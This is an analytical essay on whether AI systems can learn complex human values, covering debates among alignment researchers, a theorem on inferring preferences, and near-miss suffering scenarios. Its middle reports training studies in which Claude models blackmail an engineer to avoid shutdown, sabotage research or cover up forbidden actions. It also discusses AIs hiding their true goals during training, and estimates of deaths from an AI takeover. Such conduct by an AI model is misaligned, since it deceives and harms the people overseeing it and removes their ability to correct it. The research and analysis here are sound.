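Nobody can write down complete rules for recognising a face or speaking natural English, yet neural networks have learned to do both from examples. Complexity alone therefore doesn't stop a machine from learning a concept. If an AI could learn human values the same way, premise 3, that the goals of powerful AI systems will differ from human values, could be false even if those values are as complex as Yudkowsky thinks.

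### Learned faces and learned values

Katja Grace made this objection in her 2019 essay *But exactly how complex and fragile?* She compared forgetting to tell an AI that consciousness is good to forgetting that faces have nostrils. People make that sort of error when they write a description by hand. A network that has learned from many faces also has an imperfect idea of a face, but usually a very face-like one. Grace guessed that learned values would be slightly off in a similar way, and that such errors would destroy much less of the future's worth than a missing value.

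The model with ten goods supports her guess. Suppose a learned goal includes all ten goods but gives five of them 20% too much weight and the other five 20% too little. If V is the sum of the ten yields, the AI's plan achieves 98% of the best possible V. If V is the product of the yields and the AI's goal uses the weights as exponents, the plan achieves 90%, whereas omitting one good from the goal reduced V to zero.

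Grace also thought the fragility argument relied on an AI taking over the world suddenly, with its values fixed forever. If AI systems' role in the world grew gradually instead, people could keep modifying and replacing them. The outcome would then depend on how fast people corrected the systems compared with how fast the systems gained influence. She pointed out that many people and corporations already have aims that differ from broad human values, and that laws and social pressure keep most of them in check.

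The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that "slightly off" has no meaning until someone says how to measure the distance between two goals. Two goals that seem similar to a person might be far apart in a network's internal representation, and two that seem different might be close together. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at learning such measures. Simple hand-written rules for vision or speech would also be very fragile, but learned ones work well.

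Wentworth accepted that networks would become very good at predicting images, but he doubted that methods which find human-like concepts of trees would also find human-like concepts of value. He also asked how anyone would check whether they had, and argued that an engineer designing the world's largest bridge wouldn't rely on smaller bridges having stayed up. Shah said he was making a prediction, not offering a guarantee, so they disagreed partly about how far to trust an unverified prediction.

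A different reply is that people normally use an image generator to produce a typical face, and nobody searches all possible images for the one that scores highest as a face. A commenter on Grace's essay suggested searching for the image that a classifier scores as most cat-like. If that image looked like a cat, then the best future according to a learned version of V might be good too. Researchers have tried something similar by optimising an image to activate part of a network as strongly as possible, and they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns.

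This is the thin spike from the previous section, found in a real network. It weakens the analogy much more for an AI that searches for the highest-scoring future than for one that does what a decent person would typically do. The commenter also noted that such errors might be so rare that only a search aimed at them would find them.

### The argument over GPT-4

Large language models made Grace's guess testable. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which gave sensible answers to most everyday moral questions. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares should therefore expect alignment to be easier than they had thought.

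Barnett claimed that they had expected two separate difficulties: specifying a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and making an AI care about that function. He didn't accuse them of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. As evidence that they expected the first difficulty, he cited an Arbital article that names complexity of value as a central difficulty in identifying valuable outcomes for an AI. He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. The first problem Soares mentioned was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

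Barnett argued that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first problem. He said that someone could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement nearly as reliable as an average person's, in words anyone could read, and that developers could soon use a model like this as the value function when training other systems. He suspected that MIRI's researchers had been pessimistic because they expected machines to master language only just before becoming powerful enough to take over, too late to help. In 2010 Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to someone who wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect such language ability so early.

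Yudkowsky replied in the discussion beneath Barnett's essay that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting a particular goal into the AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human wishes made this harder because there was more to get in. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might well use them, but a lack of smooth bearings isn't what prevents anyone from building it.

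Bensinger replied that the instruction "ask GPT what's good" is very short, but so is an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers. He argued that neither solves alignment unless someone can explain how to use the answer. A commenter objected that a stranger on the telephone knows little about the decision and thinks more slowly than the AI, while a language model inside the AI would share the AI's knowledge and could follow its whole train of thought.

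Soares thought that GPT-4's judgements weren't in the right format to connect to a superintelligent optimiser. Barnett asked him to name something people could do that the next generation of models couldn't. Soares suggested training a model only on data from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to propose an indirect answer such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but he considered this test only loosely related to the ability in dispute.

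Barnett's historical argument is stronger than Yudkowsky's. His quotations show that MIRI's researchers presented specifying values as a serious difficulty, and Yudkowsky mostly replies to a claim that Barnett had expressly rejected. But in its 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, MIRI proposed the solution that language models now partly provide. It suggested building systems that learn human intentions from training data, as image classifiers learn to identify cats.

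GPT-4's success doesn't show that human values are simple. One commenter estimated that the model was about a thousand times the size of the human genome, so it had room for a very long description of them. Barnett said his main point was that people now had a cheap, usable representation of human values, whether or not those values were simple.

### Knowing values, pointing to them and acting on them

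The exchange is easier to follow if we separate three things an AI developer might achieve:

1. The AI can predict what people value.
2. The objective used to train it rewards what people value.
3. The trained AI acts on those values, including in situations unlike its training.

GPT-4's answers are strong evidence of the first and also help with the second. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a network that scores the language model's outputs. As Stephen McAleese pointed out in a comment on Barnett's essay, a reward model can start as a copy of a language model, in which case it should begin with everything that model has learned about people.

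The third can fail even if the second succeeds. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked Barnett which goal he expected an AI to learn from such training. It might learn to produce outcomes that the reward model scores highly, outcomes that the reward model would score highly if nobody had tampered with it, or outcomes that are good for people. An AI with any of these goals could earn the same reward in training. But only an AI with the first goal would have a reason to alter the reward model if it later got the chance.

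Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from what language models have learned. He told GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad argues that only a system with a primitive understanding of morality would need programmers to spell out every exception.

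Thorstad makes a similar argument about goals that go wrong in new situations. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, and he thinks broader training makes these errors rarer and smaller. He may be right, but his conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because the model only described what it would do.

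According to Bensinger, we should expect the third achievement to lag behind the first because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A mind that reasons badly about chemistry will make predictions that fail, and it will probably reason badly about other subjects too, but a mind can predict chemical reactions perfectly well without caring about people.

One commenter replied that training can correct bad preferences as well as false beliefs. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, a bad preference lowers the AI's reward as much as a false belief does. The feedback also becomes more detailed as the AI improves. For example, an AI that has learned never to lie can lose reward for telling the truth to Nazis, and so learn the exception.

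Bensinger then described an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi but believes it will calculate more of them if it does what its programmers want. It behaves just like an AI with the intended goal, so training can't select for one over the other. A commenter on Grace's essay concluded from cases like this that if an AI hides its real goal during training, nothing keeps that goal close to human values, and it might be completely different from them.

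V may be short given what a language model already knows, as the discussion of conditional complexity suggested, but a commenter on Barnett's essay points out that wrong goals become shorter too. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its probability. If human values take 40 bits to specify and some other goal that earns the same reward takes 30, the other goal is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely. A better model of the world might reduce the figures to 20 and 10 bits without changing the ratio. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real difference or even which goal is shorter.

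Another commenter asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 was only predicting human preferences and had none of its own. People who say that current training doesn't make models "really" care seldom explain what evidence would change their minds. Vojta Kovarik, who sides with Yudkowsky, granted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense. He thought the difficulty was making powerful AIs care robustly, so that they would still care in new situations and after much more optimisation. He would have been more optimistic if developers could build models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules.

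### Preferences and mistakes

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a person wants. They imagine an AI that watches a person to learn their preferences, and make its task as easy as possible by assuming it already knows what the person would do in every situation. This complete description of behaviour is the person's policy, π.

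The AI has to split π into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants by scoring each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The two parts fit the evidence if p(R) = π.

The first theorem is that every possible reward function R fits the behaviour π, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π. An AI with no other information also can't protect itself against choosing the wrong R. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

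Scientists have a similar problem, since endlessly many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this preference doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Running p on R produces π and takes only a few more instructions, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than π. But three absurd kinds of pair are hardly longer than π. The table shows them for a person who always chooses tea over coffee.

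| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants exactly what they do | 1 for tea, 0 for coffee | Picks the highest reward |
| The person wants the opposite of what they do | −1 for tea, 0 for coffee | Picks the lowest reward |
| The person wants nothing | 0 for both | Outputs "tea" whatever the reward |

The result about negated pairs applies to sensible explanations as well. Suppose a woman wants to stay healthy but smokes when she is under stress. A sensible explanation gives her a reward R for health and a planner p that fails under stress. Now define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

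(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The second explanation is that she wants to ruin her health but plans so perversely that she usually protects it. Both explanations predict that she will smoke on exactly the same occasions.

The algebra is correct for every planner and reward function. The claim that both explanations are about equally simple requires a programming language in which inserting the two minus signs adds at most a small number of bits, c. Since negating a pair twice restores the original, the lengths of the two explanations can differ by at most c bits. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, neither can be more than 2ᶜ times as likely as the other. The theorem therefore removes one reason for preferring R to −R, but it doesn't imply that an AI would choose −R.

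Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that any sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would mislead the AI. One reason they give is that a sensible explanation has to record the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and individuals change their minds about it, so behaviour alone doesn't settle which explanation is sensible.

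An AI therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or how rational they are, which Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions. If people always chose perfectly, observing them in every possible environment would determine R, apart from its scale and an added constant. But people don't, and an AI that assumed they did would conclude that the smoker wanted every cigarette. A common alternative is to assume that people make random errors but choose better options more often. This fits behaviour better, but a mistake that someone makes repeatedly still looks like a preference.

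A much weaker assumption, that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, would exclude the negated pair, because behavior that does better than random under R does worse than random under −R. This assumption still wouldn't tell the AI which of the smoker's actions were mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI infer the rest from enough data, but they don't prove that any particular set would. They note that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, and infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation.

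Language models learn from text in which people describe their wishes, regret their choices and criticise each other's mistakes. Under the theorem, writing is more behaviour, which a reversed reward could also explain. Developers get around this by assuming that what people say about their values is mostly true. This normative assumption is reasonable, although Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that the order of survey questions can change what people say they value.

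The proof does not require the observed agent to be human, so a tester who watches an AI behave well faces the same ambiguity about what the AI wants.

### How far trained values carry over

Experiments on language models show that this ambiguity matters in practice. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discussed the model's specification, a text setting out how it should behave, and then on examples of good conduct. Two models that saw identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents had described different specifications.

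In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had found in 2025 that AI models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different data.

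| Additional training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

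A token is a word or part of a word. The second row is surprising because every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the tests. To produce the examples with reasons, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, then deleted the instructions before training. The model made the same choices in both sets of examples but explained them better in the set with reasons.

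The last row is the best evidence that values carry over. In the tests, the AI faced a dilemma and could act on it with software tools, whereas in the training data a human user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. But the advice had to be good. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

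The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment than models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A model can therefore score low on a test for misbehavior just because it has learned that test.

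In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well, without any example conversations about dilemmas. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also tended to blackmail less.

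They didn't improve perfectly together. After this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour had a related cause. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so in an unfamiliar dilemma the model may have defaulted to behaving like the AIs in the fiction it was trained on. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

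Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their study covered a few kinds of misbehaviour, mostly in small and medium-sized models, and can't rule out harmful conduct in situations that nobody tested. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating. Training can spread bad conduct as well as good, as a later section describes.

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's researchers were more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without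 writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to tell from a model's written reasoning why it behaved well, so Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

### From good answers to strong optimisation

This evidence weakens the argument that values are too complex to specify. An AI doesn't need a hand-written list of everything people care about, and Barnett is right that complexity is now mainly a reason for developers to have an AI learn values. Lindsey's findings and those of Kutasov and colleagues are mixed on whether a model acts on the values it has learned.

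None of the experiments tested what happens when an AI optimises the world very strongly for learned values, and Barnett set this question aside. He wrote that he still found the fragility argument plausible, for instance if an AI shared every human value except the objection to murder. He also thought that a specification as good as a human's might produce "weird bugs" if an AI optimised it to the extreme. He hoped that millions of well-aligned AIs of roughly human ability would help people deal with these bugs.

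The AI researcher David Krueger gave a reason why an AI whose values seem good in conversation could still be dangerous as a robot. If an AI's values differ slightly from a person's, the difference may never matter in a chatbot, which can affect the world only through text. A robot with the same values can take many more actions, so it has more chances to find one that scores well by its own values and badly by the person's.

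An AI with firm limits on its actions might not need to share human values in such detail. Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that the motives that matter most for safety are the ones that make an AI reject opportunities to go rogue. These motives apply to actions rather than long-term outcomes, and they could be quite unlike human ones as long as they led to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation the AI actually met. Such an AI could have a poor idea of the ideal future and still leave people in control of their own future. Carlsmith admits that this argument doesn't answer all the standard worries about relying on such limits.

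## How a nearly correct goal could cause more suffering than a random one

If human values are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, then so are goals that call for human-like suffering. A mind that can suffer as people do is complicated, and an AI that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to include such minds in its ideal future. The complexity of value is therefore a reason to doubt that an arbitrary goal would lead to torment. But developers try to make an AI pursue what people want, and a goal that narrowly misses human values may still call for a future full of minds.

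### Why most wrong goals would only kill

Yudkowsky accepts the argument about target size and considers hyperexistential catastrophe a smaller target than ordinary destruction. On Arbital, his example of a fate worse than death is "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", Harlan Ellison's story about a computer that keeps the last humans alive to torture them. He argues that this would require an AI that specifically wanted or identified outcomes of very low value. He thinks ordinary destruction requires much less, because the design of any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to many designs that would destroy it.

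An invented example shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose again that each extra bit halves a goal's probability, and that a goal that calls for suffering minds takes 100 more bits to describe than one that calls for paperclips. The paperclip goal is then 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely. Describing a mind from scratch would surely take far more than 100 extra bits.

The calculation covers only AIs whose goals include suffering minds. An indifferent AI might still create such minds because they were useful, as a later section discusses. The calculation also assumes that nothing about people has shaped the AI's goal, which is doubtful for a system that learned from human writing. If a model has a detailed concept of a person, it may take only a few more bits to make people part of its goal, whether they are flourishing or in agony.

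DiGiovanni agrees that most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, so most failures of alignment are unlikely to produce an AI with the goal of increasing it. He thinks a training method that almost succeeds is more dangerous in this respect, because it makes suffering highly relevant to the AI's decisions. He also describes a massive increase in suffering as a relatively simple condition, whereas a utopia needs many things to go right at once. If so, there are more possible futures full of suffering than good ones, though still far fewer than empty ones.

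### Misconfigured minds

Tomasik uses "near miss" to mean an AI that ends up almost aligned and does enormous harm. On the website Reducing Suffering, he calls his more realistic example MisconfiguredMinds. People ask an AI to fill its future light cone with as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds are a little abnormal. The creatures might have depression, anxiety, schizophrenia or some other condition that makes their lives very bad. Tomasik expects much less suffering per mind here than in SignFlip, his example of an AI that pursues the exact opposite of human values, because nobody is optimising for suffering, but the AI would make these creatures wherever it could reach.

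An AI with a nearly correct goal might try to create a great many happy minds, as people want, but be wrong about what happiness is. It would then repeat that error across the universe, and the minds it created could suffer. A paperclip maximiser could have an even worse idea of happiness, but it would have no reason to create minds based on it.

The harm also depends on what people ask the AI for. A negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, would not ask for a universe of happy creatures, so Tomasik thinks that view avoids this near miss best. People who cared about cows or digital minds as well as humans might make the outcome worse, since the AI could perhaps create more of those minds than human minds with the same resources.

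Near misses also happen without AI. Tomasik describes mercy release, a Buddhist tradition of freeing doomed animals that has become a business in which people buy animals to release them. Some Buddhist organisations have ordered birds in bulk, and hunters have waited nearby to catch them again after their release. Nobody would trap these birds for release if people didn't care about animals. Tomasik adds that human concern for animals presumably still prevents more suffering than it causes.

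An early draft essay on LessWrong, *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, argues that nearly friendly AIs can be more dangerous than AIs that nobody tried to make friendly ("FAI" stands for friendly AI). In its example, an AI truly loves humanity but concludes, through reasoning too long for anyone to follow, that people should be put down like an old, sick dog. It makes a virus that keeps everyone intensely happy until they die. This would be a catastrophe, but the result is still extinction, after a period of happiness. A near miss would have to leave suffering behind to be worse than extinction.

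### Losing a good and losing an aversion

Whether a nearly correct goal causes more suffering than a random one depends largely on which part of human values it lacks. If it lacks a good, such as novelty, the future's value tends to fall towards zero, but if it lacks an aversion, such as the dislike of suffering or coercion, that value can fall below zero.

Suppose the value of a future with people in it is

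V = 5 + s − 3s,

where s is the amount of suffering, from 0 to 10. The 5 is the value of people's lives apart from hardship. The second term stands for goods that come only with hardship, such as courage and hard-won achievement, and the third for how bad the suffering is. Extinction has a value of 0.

| What the AI's goal omits | What the AI chooses | V |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | People, with s = 0 | 5 |
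| The goods that come with hardship (+s) | People, with s = 0 | 5 |
| The value of people's lives (5) | Extinction, if keeping people costs anything at all | 0 |
| The badness of suffering (−3s) | People, with s = 10 | −15 |

The AI in the last row shares two of the three human values in the example. The future it creates gets 15, the highest score available under its own goal, but is much worse than extinction.

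The pattern holds more generally. Write V as G − B, where G is everything good in a future and B is everything bad. Neither is ever negative, and extinction contains none of either. Suppose the AI's goal includes all of B but only some of the goods, G′. The AI could always choose extinction and score 0, so whatever future it prefers must satisfy

G′ − B ≥ 0.

An AI that counts everything bad but leaves out some goods can't choose a future worse than extinction, however many goods it leaves out. It would choose a future over extinction only if the goods it counts at least equal the bad, and the goods it leaves out can only add to the total. If it instead counts every good but only some of the bad, the same reasoning shows only that the good at least equals the bad it counts, and the uncounted bad could be much larger.

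The proof requires that the AI can choose extinction and that it counts only good things as good. MisconfiguredMinds violates the second condition. The AI in that case may be strongly averse to suffering, but it counts damaged minds as happy, so its G′ is larger than the real G.

It isn't always obvious whether a value is a good or an aversion. Yudkowsky describes a mind without boredom that repeats one excellent experience forever. If the repetition doesn't bother it, the mind has lost a good. But if an AI without boredom made ordinary people relive the same hour repeatedly, they would remember the earlier repetitions and come to dread the next, so the AI would have ignored an aversion.

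An AI that valued long, healthy lives but gave no weight to consent might lock everyone in a safe room. If it also ignored people's wish to die when life became unbearable, its respect for life, which is a real human value, would lead it to keep them alive and suffering with no way to escape.

### A risk that rises and then falls

Tomasik draws a curve in which the risk of a near miss peaks somewhere between no alignment research and perfect alignment research. With no alignment research, he assumes that the result is something like a paperclip maximiser and the risk is about zero. With perfect alignment research, the AI shares human values and the risk is again zero. The curve resembles the Laffer curve in economics, where a tax raises nothing at a rate of 0%, the most at a rate in between, and nothing at 100% because people stop earning taxable income.

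A simple model produces this shape. Suppose the AI's goal includes both good terms from the example above with probability p, and independently includes the aversion to suffering with probability p. Better alignment research raises p. If the good terms are missing, the future is empty. If they are present but the aversion is missing, the result is a near miss, which has probability p(1 − p).

| p | Chance of a good future | Chance of a near miss | Expected V |
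|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 19% | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | −2.5 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 19% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 9% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 5 |

The chance of a near miss is highest when p is 0.5. The expected value of the future is lowest earlier, at 0.375, because the chance of a good future also rises with p. Between 0.375 and 0.5, better research makes a near miss more likely but raises the expected value. The expected value remains below that of certain extinction until p reaches 0.75. More research could therefore be worthwhile now even if it would have been better never to start. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering could reach a different conclusion from someone who also cares about creating happiness.

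The position of the peak depends on the assumptions. If there are ten separate aversions and losing any one is enough for disaster, the chance of a near miss is p(1 − p¹⁰). This peaks at 72%, when p is 0.79, so research would have to get quite far before the risk began to fall. But an AI that learns what people enjoy may nearly always learn what they dread, since people tend to write about both. If it always learned the two together, there would be no near misses of this kind at any level of p.

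Nobody has measured the real curve. Tomasik's has no units, and it is unclear what researchers would measure, since no existing AI can fill a galaxy with minds. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues described earlier are only loosely comparable. Even their weaker kinds of training made a model misbehave somewhat less often, but sabotage and blackmail in a fictional office are very different from building minds, and the model had already had a great deal of training in human values beforehand.

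### Whether near misses are the worst case

The curve shows only the risk from near misses, and Tomasik doubts that they involve more suffering overall than other outcomes. One reason is that the AI in MisconfiguredMinds may understand human values well enough to avoid the worst kinds of agony, such as torture or being eaten alive. A paperclip maximiser would simulate creatures in unbearable pain if it found a use for them.

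This comparison depends on how many minds each AI creates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the near-miss AI uses all its resources to create minds with a value of −1 each, while the paperclip maximiser uses a millionth of its resources to create minds with a value of −1,000 each, and that every mind requires the same amount of resources. The near miss is then a thousand times worse in total. The two would be equally bad if the paperclip maximiser used a thousandth of its resources this way. Nobody knows what the real share would be, or whether it would be above zero.

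Tomasik's other reason is that many near-miss AIs might misunderstand what makes something sentient and could fill the universe with things they mistook for minds but that felt nothing. Such an AI might create far less sentience than one that shared human values, and therefore perhaps less suffering. This reason compares near misses with successful alignment, so it doesn't show that they would cause less suffering than a paperclip maximizer. It does raise doubts about the right-hand end of the curve, where near-miss risk is zero but other suffering may remain. Tomasik notes that human impulses aren't entirely benevolent; many religious believers, for instance, have regarded eternal torture as just.

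A nearly correct goal might also keep the most important aversions. Avoiding agony is among the strongest and most widely shared human preferences, so training would have many chances to instil it. In the example above, if the AI counts suffering at w per unit instead of 3, its goal is 5 + s − ws, and it chooses no suffering as long as w is above 1. It could underrate the badness of suffering by almost two thirds and still choose the best future. This fits Grace's guess that a learned goal would get the weights slightly wrong instead of leaving a value out.

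A strong aversion doesn't help if the AI fails to recognise what it is averse to, which is the problem in MisconfiguredMinds. An intelligent AI would probably notice that its creatures were miserable and that nobody had wanted this, but that would help only if it cared. It would fix them if its goal referred to whatever makes creatures happy, but not if its goal referred to a particular brain design that it had once classed as happy.

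Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall. His strongest reason for thinking they might be is that in a small group of cases, the AI's goals would be the exact opposite of human values, or close to it. Those cases could be so bad that they matter even if they are very unlikely.

### Misaligned AI that keeps people alive

People also disagree about whether a misaligned AI would certainly kill everyone alive today. Death would prevent them from suffering under it for long, but if the AI might keep them alive, they could experience any outcome on the scale, including prolonged suffering.

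Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for humanity would kill everyone. It could use the energy in living things, and people would freeze anyway if it enclosed the Sun to collect its light. It would also have a reason to stop humanity from building a rival. Christiano replied in the discussion that sparing people would take only between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. For humanity, a trillionth would be about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on things like respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He concluded that even a tiny preference for humans to survive or to die would outweigh the gain from using up their resources.

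*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives numerical guesses about whether an AI that took over would keep people alive. The main downside for the AI would be a delay to its industrial expansion, probably of less than a month. The notes give around an 85% chance that an AI would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, either because it cared or because others, such as aliens, would reward it. They give about a 20% chance that a slight motivation would not be enough, for instance because several AIs were racing each other and none could risk the delay.

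After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill, Redwood Research guesses that a takeover has about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. One commenter accepted the general reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10–15%.

An AI with a very small motivation to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them on computers. Redwood Research's estimate of deaths also includes anyone whom the AI turns into a very different person without their informed consent, even if they are still alive, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. The notes mention fates worse than death as a possibility but don't give them a probability.

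An AI with a nearly correct goal might produce an outcome worse than extinction. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so its goals might end up involving something about them. Redwood Research considers this unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the state of the people now living. If it did happen, Redwood suggests that the future could be somewhat worse than nothing, though probably much less bad than if an AI had optimised for suffering.

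Soares doubts for a different reason that slight concern would save people. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expects it to prefer an improved copy to the original. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and then alter it to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste. An AI that did the same to humanity would produce a facsimile. The sceptical commenter on Redwood Research's notes similarly imagines crude simulated humans who say "amazing work" all day.

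These copies would have no value or disvalue if they weren't conscious. If they were conscious, the AI would have created its own version of MisconfiguredMinds, and their quality of life would depend on details nobody had checked. An AI that left existing people alone would pose less of a risk because, as another commenter on Soares's essay points out, respect for existing beings gives an AI no reason to create more.

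### What the curve implies for alignment research

Whether more alignment research raises or lowers the risk of a near miss depends on which side of the peak we are on, and Tomasik doesn't say which. He adds that alignment is very valuable under many value systems because, without it, little would promote things like happiness. He thinks someone worried about near misses could do more good by studying how to avoid them than by trying to increase or reduce alignment research in general.

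DiGiovanni thinks it unlikely that alignment work robustly reduces s-risks. It would help prevent an uncontrolled AI from using suffering minds for computation or starting destructive conflicts. But it could also increase the risk of near misses, give cruel people control of a powerful technology, or produce an AI that spreads sentient life, as many humans might want, without preventing the suffering that comes with it. Perfect alignment would remove only the first of these three risks. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* also argues that alignment may not be enough, because an AI under human control could still cause suffering on a vast scale.

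None of this implies that stopping alignment research would be safer. The left-hand end of Tomasik's curve assumes that an AI built without such research would have a goal unrelated to people. But companies train AI on human writing and feedback because they want products that do what customers ask. If all alignment researchers resigned, developers would probably still try to build AI that does what people want, only less accurately. The realistic choice may be between a crude attempt and a careful one, and in the model above the crude attempt can easily be worse.

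Avoiding the worst near misses may also be easier than full alignment. DiGiovanni suggests that coarse steering of an AI's preferences could be enough. The example in which an AI can underrate suffering by almost two thirds supports this, at least for near misses caused by a weak aversion to suffering.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky recommends the more drastic precaution of having the first advanced AIs carry out limited tasks without trying to learn human values in general. His reason is that anything with enough information to identify the best futures also has enough to identify the worst. If such an AI learns from labelled examples, people could give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. The AI's goal would then contain no description of a fate worse than death that an error could turn into a target.

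Yudkowsky's advice conflicts with the hope that detailed value learning will make AI safe, although it applies only to early systems. It also comes late for language models, which have already been trained on a great deal of text about what people dread. Developers can't easily keep that knowledge out of a model, though they could still try to keep it out of the model's goals. One commenter on Arbital doubts that an AI could, even in principle, learn what people value without learning what they dread, because learning that someone values being free of pain requires comparing it with being in pain.

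Another commenter objects that an AI trained this way would be indifferent between death and something worse. It would have no preference between human extinction and a future of torment, and it would refuse to let a severely ill person die, however much they begged.

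## Goals with the sign reversed

An AI whose goal contained all of human values would avoid the omissions described in the previous section, but reversing the sign of that goal would turn it into the worst goal possible. Yudkowsky and Tomasik both use this case to show how an attempt at alignment could end in disaster because it almost succeeded.

### The distance between V and −V

As noted earlier, adding a minus sign to a program for V turns it into a program for −V, so

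K(−V) ≤ K(V) + c,

where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity and c is the length of the added instruction, a few bytes in most programming languages. The future that ranks highest under −V is the one that ranks lowest under V.

A paperclip maximiser is far from −V in this sense. Suppose the shortest program for V is 100 megabytes and the paperclip goal takes one kilobyte. Any program that turned the paperclip goal into −V would have to be almost 100 megabytes long. If it were much shorter, combining it with the paperclip goal and a minus sign would give a program for V of less than 100 megabytes, which contradicts the assumption.

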